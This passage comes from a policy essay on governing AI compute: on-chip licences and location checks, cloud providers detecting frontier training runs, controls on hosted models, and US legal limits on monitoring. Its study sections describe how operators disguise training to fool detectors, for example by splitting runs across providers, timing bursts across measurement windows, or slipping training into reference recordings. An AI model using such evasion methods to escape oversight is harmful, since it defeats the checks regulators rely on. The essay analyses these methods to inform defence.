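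- A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee is the sealed case with a second processor that Petrie, Aarne and colleagues propose. It is easier to protect physically than scattered blocks, but it creates a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down.
- Chip makers could also adapt counters that the H100 already has for measuring its performance. This is the cheapest approach and the weakest against a hostile owner, because engineers designed the counters for finding faults and made them accessible through the chip's own control software.

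The guarantee is "flexible" because the processor's owner or the authority could load new rules after the sale. The same processor could enforce a licence this year and, under a later treaty, a limit on training runs. This is useful because nobody knows which rules AI will need in 2035. But bad rules could also be loaded, so the procedure for approving updates matters as much as the case around the chip.

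The taxonomy cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to fully develop on-chip metering, and that deploying it widely enough would take another four years. If they started at the end of 2026, metering would be widely enough deployed between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then China may make many more competitive chips of its own, which an American licence will not affect. The taxonomy warns that the development time is about as long as the period during which chip manufacturing is likely to remain concentrated enough for the controls to work.

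### A switch that others could seize

Nvidia has objected to features that would let someone disable its chips remotely. In August 2025 it said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because hackers could exploit them (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). The concern is reasonable. If millions of chips depended on one signing key, that key would be a very attractive target, and a government with legitimate control of it could use it to threaten an ally.

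An open-source design, like the one Petrie and colleagues proposed in 2024, partly addresses the complaint about backdoors. The complaint about switches remains, because the purpose of a licence is to let somebody refuse to renew it.

Dividing the authority among several parties would reduce the danger. If a licence needs signatures from k of n parties, a thief has to obtain k keys to issue a false one, and n − k + 1 parties have to refuse to sign to block a genuine one. With three signatures required from five governments, both numbers are three. Requiring all five signatures would make false licences much harder to issue, but any one government could then shut down every chip by refusing to sign new licences when the old ones expired. The choice of numbers therefore depends on which danger the designers consider worse.

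Foreign customers also have to trust the arrangement. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied existed. A real licensing requirement would give them a much better argument for buying from Huawei. Other countries might also turn to Huawei if they thought an American president could switch off the chips their hospitals and banks rely on during a trade dispute.

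Location checks should provoke less resistance, because they reveal little about what an owner is computing and cannot stop the work. They could even help foreign buyers, such as the Malaysian hospital group that now needs an American licence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that reliable proof of location could let companies keep selling chips to countries that might otherwise face stricter export controls because of smuggling.

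The trade might accept the exchange. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American server company with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval. He also complained that customers who had already passed checks now faced more of them. His support therefore depends on officials relaxing something in return. O'Gara and colleagues accept that governments might need extremely high confidence in the hardware before relaxing anything.

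### Tampering, and chips sold without the feature

A lock on a smuggled chip has to survive in a building where the owner can work on it undisturbed. Whether this is worth the effort depends on the number of chips. Suppose it costs R to find a way past the lock and then c to modify each chip, which is worth V once it works. An owner with N chips gains from tampering if

> N × (V − c) > R

If R is $100 million, c is $5,000 and V is $30,000, the owner needs more than 4,000 chips to profit. A criminal group with 500 would lose money. A state with 100,000 would gain $2.4 billion, and it might value the chips at far more than their price. These figures are invented, but they show why a lock needs to be expensive to defeat on every chip, not just difficult to defeat the first time, if it is to deter a state for long.

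*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that governance hardware can be tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof, so that interference leaves signs an inspector can find, as in nuclear inspections. This is a sensible standard for a treaty whose members let inspectors in, but it doesn't work for smuggled chips, because no inspector will ever see them. A lock on those chips has to resist the owner without the help of inspections, and O’Gara and colleagues still list protection against attackers with a state's resources as an open problem.

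None of these features would apply automatically to the chips that China already has. The A100s and H100s in the smuggling cases cannot be fitted with tamper-proof enclosures. Software updates could add some mechanisms to existing chips, but the owner of a smuggled chip would not install them. This problem shrinks with time. If the world's AI compute doubled every year and every new chip had the feature, older chips would make up one-sixteenth of the total after four years. They would matter little in a race for the largest training runs, but they could still run a stolen or open-weight model.

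### Does the hardware make up for what courts cannot do?

American enforcement abroad lacks information about where chips go and the power to stop chips that end up in the wrong place. Location checks can supply much of this information fairly soon. They are worth requiring for exports of advanced chips because they burden honest owners very little and apply to a tiny fraction of the world's chips. Their effect will still depend on conventional pressure, mainly the threat that a company whose chips go missing will get no more.

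Operating licences could make it possible to disable a chip remotely, and would probably work well against resellers and small groups. The case for them is weaker against China's government, which is the target American officials care about most and the chip owner best able to bypass the licence check. Licences might still delay it and raise its costs. That would justify paying engineers to build and attack prototypes now, but not requiring an untested mechanism in every exported chip.

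Foster plans to go further by introducing a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced AI chips. Officials would verify the licence before a chip could connect. If the law took effect before the stronger designs were ready, manufacturers would probably have to rely on the counters already in their chips, which offer the least protection against the owners Foster is worried about.

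## Cloud companies monitoring what every customer runs

On-chip licences are years away, but a cloud provider can already cut off a customer, because it owns the hardware and controls access to it. Some researchers therefore propose that cloud companies check what runs on their machines and act on what they find. This looks feasible for the customers that rent enough chips to train a frontier model. Extending the checks to everyone who uses AI does not look feasible, because even a very accurate detector would accuse far more innocent people than guilty ones.

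### Four roles for a provider

Heim and colleagues propose that cloud providers take on four roles in AI regulation:

- A securer protects customers' models and data from theft. Many providers do this well enough to stop opportunistic thieves, but not hackers with a state behind them.
- A record keeper retains information about who rented which chips and for how long.
- A verifier actively checks who the customer is and whether its computing matches what it has declared.
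- An enforcer slows, limits or ends a customer's access when the customer breaks the rules.

Governments already require airlines to do comparable work by keeping passenger records, checking identities and refusing boarding to some people. Record keeping would change little for cloud companies. Verification is more demanding because the provider has to look for violations, and it may not want to find them. Google trains its own models on its own chips, and Microsoft and Amazon have close financial ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent computing power from them. Heim and colleagues warn that such partners have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. They suggest outside scrutiny, a whistleblower scheme and possibly licences for providers.

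### What a provider can infer

A provider can estimate how much computing a customer could have done from the bill alone:

> compute available = number of chips × effective speed × time

The 10,000 H100s in the earlier example could reach the EU's threshold in about a month. Heim and colleagues call this kind of estimate compute accounting. It gives an upper limit on the computing power used to train any single model, because the customer may have trained fifty small models instead of one large one, or spent the month running models to answer questions.

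To tell frontier training from other work, such as running a chatbot, the provider needs workload classification, which means inferring the type of computing from its outward signs. In 2024 Heim and colleagues expected frontier training to occupy tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with the chips exchanging data in regular patterns and sending little to the internet. A chatbot service, by contrast, receives questions and sends answers all day. Providers already keep power, network and hardware records that can reveal these differences.

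A customer can hardly alter the record of how many chips it rented, even if it gives a false name. It can change the pattern of its computing, though this usually slows the work. It can also split a training run among several providers so that each sees only a fraction. Heim and colleagues compare this to the way criminals break up a bank transfer to avoid a reporting limit. They recommend that providers record the rate of computing as well as the total, and share information in ways that protect privacy.

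Under the suggested procedure, the provider verifies the identity of any customer that wants a very large cluster and asks what the cluster is for. Software then compares the answer with the measurements, and staff follow up when the two disagree or the comparison is inconclusive. This is practical when a provider has a few dozen such customers.

### Tests against customers who cheat

When Heim and colleagues proposed this monitoring, the best evidence came from earlier research in which software distinguished AI workloads across ten model designs with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues were cautious about the result because the earlier researchers had mostly run the workloads themselves, in tidier conditions than those in a commercial data centre. A 5% error rate might also be too high if each mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

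Three studies tested the harder case, in which somebody disguises training as other work. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as temperature, power and memory use. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a sensor clamped around the power cable of a single H200 chip. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used the same kind of sensor but compared its signal with recordings of permitted work, so the detector needed no examples of cheating.

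| Study | Main result | Training in disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2% accuracy; mistook other work for training 3.06% of the time | Caught 43–87% when the cheat knew how an earlier detector worked and used an unfamiliar disguise |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% accuracy on AI models the detector had not seen | Caught at least 99% for three unfamiliar disguises and 48–88% for a fourth, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
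| Kimpson | One false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work | Flagged at least 99.9% of five-second windows |

Rahman and Tajdari ran about 1,400 AI, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and other jobs on nine types of chip. Over five rounds, they devised ways to disguise training and then retrained the detector to recognise them. In the last round, the cheater could study the previous round's detector. One disguise ran four seconds of training across the boundary between two five-second windows, so that training never filled most of either window. Such disguises evaded the existing detector up to 94% of the time, but worked less well after it was retrained on similar ones.

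The cheat's main difficulty is hiding the physical signs of training. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as only processing it, and periodically updating the model causes a distinctive dip in power use. Gargiulo and Kulp found that their four methods of disguising these signs slowed training by 28–69%. At 69%, the 104-day training run described earlier would take about eleven months.

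Training that uses several chips was also easier to detect, because the chips have to exchange data. Rahman and Tajdari caught at least 99.6% of it, even when it was disguised in ways that were new to the detector. This is encouraging for rules on large training runs, although their biggest test used eight chips and a frontier run uses many thousands.

The reliability of these methods also depends on who might be lying. A customer who rents chips has little control over the readings because the provider runs the underlying system. The provider, however, could forge them to deceive a government. A sensor on the cable avoids this problem, but an inspector has to install it and make sure nobody interferes with it. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) instead explores inferring activity from delays in the chip's responses, even when its owner controls the software.

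Kimpson's detector found all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds. A serious weakness is that the operator can cheat while the inspector is making the reference recordings. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 honest ones used to set the alarm, the detector missed one kind of hidden training completely and raised no false alarms that might have warned the inspector.

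False alarms are also a problem at scale. If each chip in a 10,000-chip cluster produced one every 8.8 hours, inspectors would face about 27,000 a day. That rate is uncertain because it is based on a single alarm. Combining signals from many chips should help, but Kimpson tested only one chip and a small model.

Even if these detectors worked perfectly, they would show only that a customer is training a model. That would help enforce a rule on large training runs but would do little against fraud or hacking, which mostly rely on finished models.

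### A billion users

A cloud company sees OpenAI as one customer, even though roughly a billion people use OpenAI's products. To monitor all of those users, the cloud company would have to inspect requests it normally cannot read, or have OpenAI inspect them on its behalf.

Suppose somebody overcame that obstacle and built a detector that catches 99% of malicious users and wrongly flags only 0.1% of innocent ones. The table shows how it would perform on a billion users, one in a million of whom is malicious, and on 200 very large cloud customers, two of whom are breaking the rules. All the figures are invented.

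| | A billion users | 200 large customers |
|---|---|---|
| Offenders | 1,000 | 2 |
| Offenders flagged, on average | 990 | 1.98 |
| Innocent parties flagged, on average | About 1 million | 0.198 |
| Chance that an alarm is right | 0.1% | 91% |

The detector is equally accurate in both cases, but offenders are so rare among a billion users that nearly all its alarms are false. If staff spent half an hour on each alarm, they would need about 500,000 hours to find the 990 offenders. If the company suspended accounts first and investigated later, about a million innocent people would lose access.

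Many alarms would still be wrong under more favorable assumptions. If one user in 10,000 were malicious, about 9% of alarms would be right. With the original number of offenders, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to one in a million for half the alarms to be right.

Existing detectors fall far short of that. If the 3.06% false-positive rate that Rahman and Tajdari measured applied to individual users, the detector would flag more than 30 million innocent people. Among the 200 large customers, it would flag about six innocent companies along with the two offenders. Only a quarter of those alarms would be correct, but a regulator could call all eight companies in a day. This comparison is only rough, because the 3.06% figure describes short stretches of computing rather than customers.

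Frequent checks would also produce more mistakes. With the better hypothetical detector, checking the 198 honest companies every day for a year would produce about 72 false alarms if the errors were independent. A small team could still handle that many. Heim and colleagues envision this sort of oversight, which would ignore the vast majority of computing jobs.

### Controls on finished models

Many controls on individual users already exist, mostly at the companies that offer finished models. *Beyond Training* classifies 20 of them. Six monitor use, for example by counting the tokens in each request. Seven verify claims, such as which model produced an answer. The other seven enforce rules, for instance by filtering answers, limiting how many requests a user can make or closing an account.

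Fifteen of the 20 have commercial components in use today, but they may not all work as regulation. Companies count tokens for billing and limit requests to share out capacity, but a regulator would need more reliable versions. Two of the remaining five could be ready within a few years, two require substantial research, and measuring the energy used by each request is still speculative.

The paper then assesses how well each control would work against different opponents. Thirteen are adequate against an individual user with few resources, six against a moderately capable user, and three against a highly capable one. None is adequate against a state that operates the AI system itself. Seventeen fail outright, mainly because a state can run a model on its own hardware, where no company counts its requests or filters the answers. The other three offer partial protection: secure hardware that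 proves what is running, digital signatures on an AI system's actions, and limits on requests.

These ratings are judgments rather than test results. One researcher assigned them, and a second person independently rated only seven of the controls, agreeing exactly on five. The evidence comes from four large platforms, three of which the paper examined in detail. Some scores are debatable. For example, the paper counts safety reports as adequate protection against someone who modifies a model, but acknowledges that this person could refuse to run the tests or alter the results. The finding about states is more persuasive than any individual score because it follows from who owns the hardware.

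### Computing that the provider cannot read

Cloud companies increasingly sell services that prevent the companies themselves from seeing what customers do. Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and on the network, but a processor usually has to decrypt data before working on it. Confidential computing keeps the decrypted data inside a protected area of the hardware, called a trusted execution environment, which the cloud company's staff and software cannot read.

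Before sending any data, the customer can verify what software the hardware is running. The processor calculates a digital fingerprint of the software in the protected area and signs it with a secret key. The customer checks the signature and the fingerprint, and releases the data only if both are correct. Some modern processors, including the H100, have this feature.

This makes it harder for a provider to inspect a suspicious job, but it could also give regulators better evidence. Without revealing its model, a developer might prove that it ran a required safety test or left a certain dataset out of training. Heim and colleagues saw promise in such proofs but noted that nobody had fully validated them in commercial use. *Beyond Training* reviewed four platforms' documentation from May 2026 and found that none offered this protection for ordinary requests to their hosted models.

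Mathematical proofs that do not rely on secure hardware are further off, because producing one for the largest models takes far too much computation to be commercially practical.

Under confidential computing, a cloud provider still knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long, and it can measure the power those chips draw. It can therefore estimate the customer's training compute.

### What US law might allow

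In *Compute Monitoring*, Lu (2025) argues that US constitutional law makes a similar distinction between the quantity of computing and its content. The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches by the government, but in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) the Supreme Court held that it did not protect the telephone numbers a person dialled, because the caller had given them to the telephone company. The Court distinguished these numbers from what the caller said. Lu thinks chip-hours and payment details resemble the dialled numbers, while an encrypted model or dataset resembles the conversation.

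The Fourth Amendment does not restrict a company that voluntarily searches its own systems. But if a law requires the search, a court may treat the company as an agent of the government. Lu points to *United States v. Miller* (2020), in which an appeals court held that Google was not acting for the government when it voluntarily scanned for images of child abuse. Federal law required Google to report images it knew about, but not to look for them. A duty to report known training runs would therefore be legally safer than a duty to search every customer's files.

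Automatic alarms also raise a legal difficulty, because American appeals courts disagree about whether investigators need a warrant to open a file that software has flagged but no employee has looked at. Under the stricter view, a system that flagged a million people might require a million staff reviews or a great many warrants.

Lu also considers the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. Courts often let the government require companies to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts, and the size of a training run probably qualifies. An order to report whether a model could help criminals would face a stricter test, because the answer is a matter of judgment. Lu argues that forcing a provider to write software to break its own encryption would probably be unconstitutional. Apple made this argument in 2016 when the FBI wanted it to unlock a gunman's iPhone,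 but the FBI found another way into the phone before the courts settled the question.

Other lawyers disagree. The legal scholar Orin Kerr has argued that encryption does not by itself create a right to privacy, and some commentators think code that merely performs a function is not speech. Lu's stronger conclusions are therefore predictions about what courts would do, and they concern only the United States. But the advice to collect chip-hours rather than private files is sensible anywhere, because chip-hours are easier to collect and do less damage if they leak. Lu accepts that regulators would learn less about the actual danger as a result.

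Monitoring individual requests is more intrusive still. *Beyond Training* compares the legal structure of such monitoring to that of communications surveillance rather than financial reporting. A record that a company rented 10,000 chips reveals something about its plans, but a person's questions to a chatbot may reveal an illness, a crime or an intention to leave a spouse.

### Users no cloud can see

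Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine avoids all of this, because no provider is keeping records or able to close their account. The user can also train the model further to remove its safeguards.

Open-weight models have generally trailed the best closed ones, but *Beyond Training* finds that they are reaching capabilities that used to require cloud-scale hardware. Thorough monitoring of closed models may therefore only delay a determined user's access to a given capability.

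The delay is longer for someone with only a home computer. The 800-gigabyte model described earlier fits on a server with eight H200s, which have 141 gigabytes of memory each. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a powerful gaming chip, has 32 gigabytes. Compressing the model from two bytes per parameter to half a byte reduces it to 200 gigabytes, which still requires at least seven of these chips. A model with 30 billion parameters, compressed the same way, takes up 15 gigabytes and fits on one. The largest open-weight models are therefore most useful to people who can buy or rent a server, while most people at home must use smaller ones.

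They can partly make up for this by letting a model work for longer. Goemans and colleagues cite the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.2, which beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Users can also pool their machines through networks such as Petals, which split a request among computers in different places so that no single machine has to hold the whole model.

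The option of using private hardware weakens the case for monitoring all cloud customers. If half of the 1,000 malicious users in the earlier example moved to their own machines, the detector would find 495 offenders instead of 990, but would still flag about a million innocent people. The users who leave are also likely to be the most careful.

### Should consumer chips be exempt?

Governments could try to close this gap by monitoring consumer chips too. Rahman and Tajdari note that most proposals leave these chips out. Their detector worked on three consumer chips, including one in a laptop, so it is possible to recognise training at home.

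The owner of a home computer controls its software and could forge the readings. To prevent this, Rahman and Tajdari say a chip would need tamper-resistant readings, a secure channel for sending them and protection for the monitoring program. A government would have to put these protections into computers that people use for games, homework and private letters. The government would then receive alarms about students and hobbyists who train small models, which is legal and almost always harmless. Older chips would remain outside the system for years, and people who most wanted to hide what they run would have good reason to keep them.

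There are reasonable arguments against an exemption. Small models are becoming more capable, so a dangerous capability that requires a data centre today may later need only a gaming chip. Somebody could also assemble a large cluster from consumer parts. If a gaming chip did a quarter of the useful work of an H100, 40,000 gaming chips would match the 10,000 H100s in the earlier example, ignoring their slower connections. If the law exempted any chip marketed for gaming, makers would also have an incentive to market more powerful chips that way.

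The arguments about clusters and labels justify limiting the exemption rather than removing it. A threshold based on total processing performance, like the one in the US rule on rented chips, could cover large clusters whatever the maker calls the chips. Sellers would notice an order for 40,000 chips, but someone who bought one or two would have nothing to report.

The argument about small models is harder to answer, because it concerns a single person with a single chip. Monitoring that chip would still accomplish little, because it might show that the owner was running a model, as millions of other people do, but not what the owner wanted the answers for.
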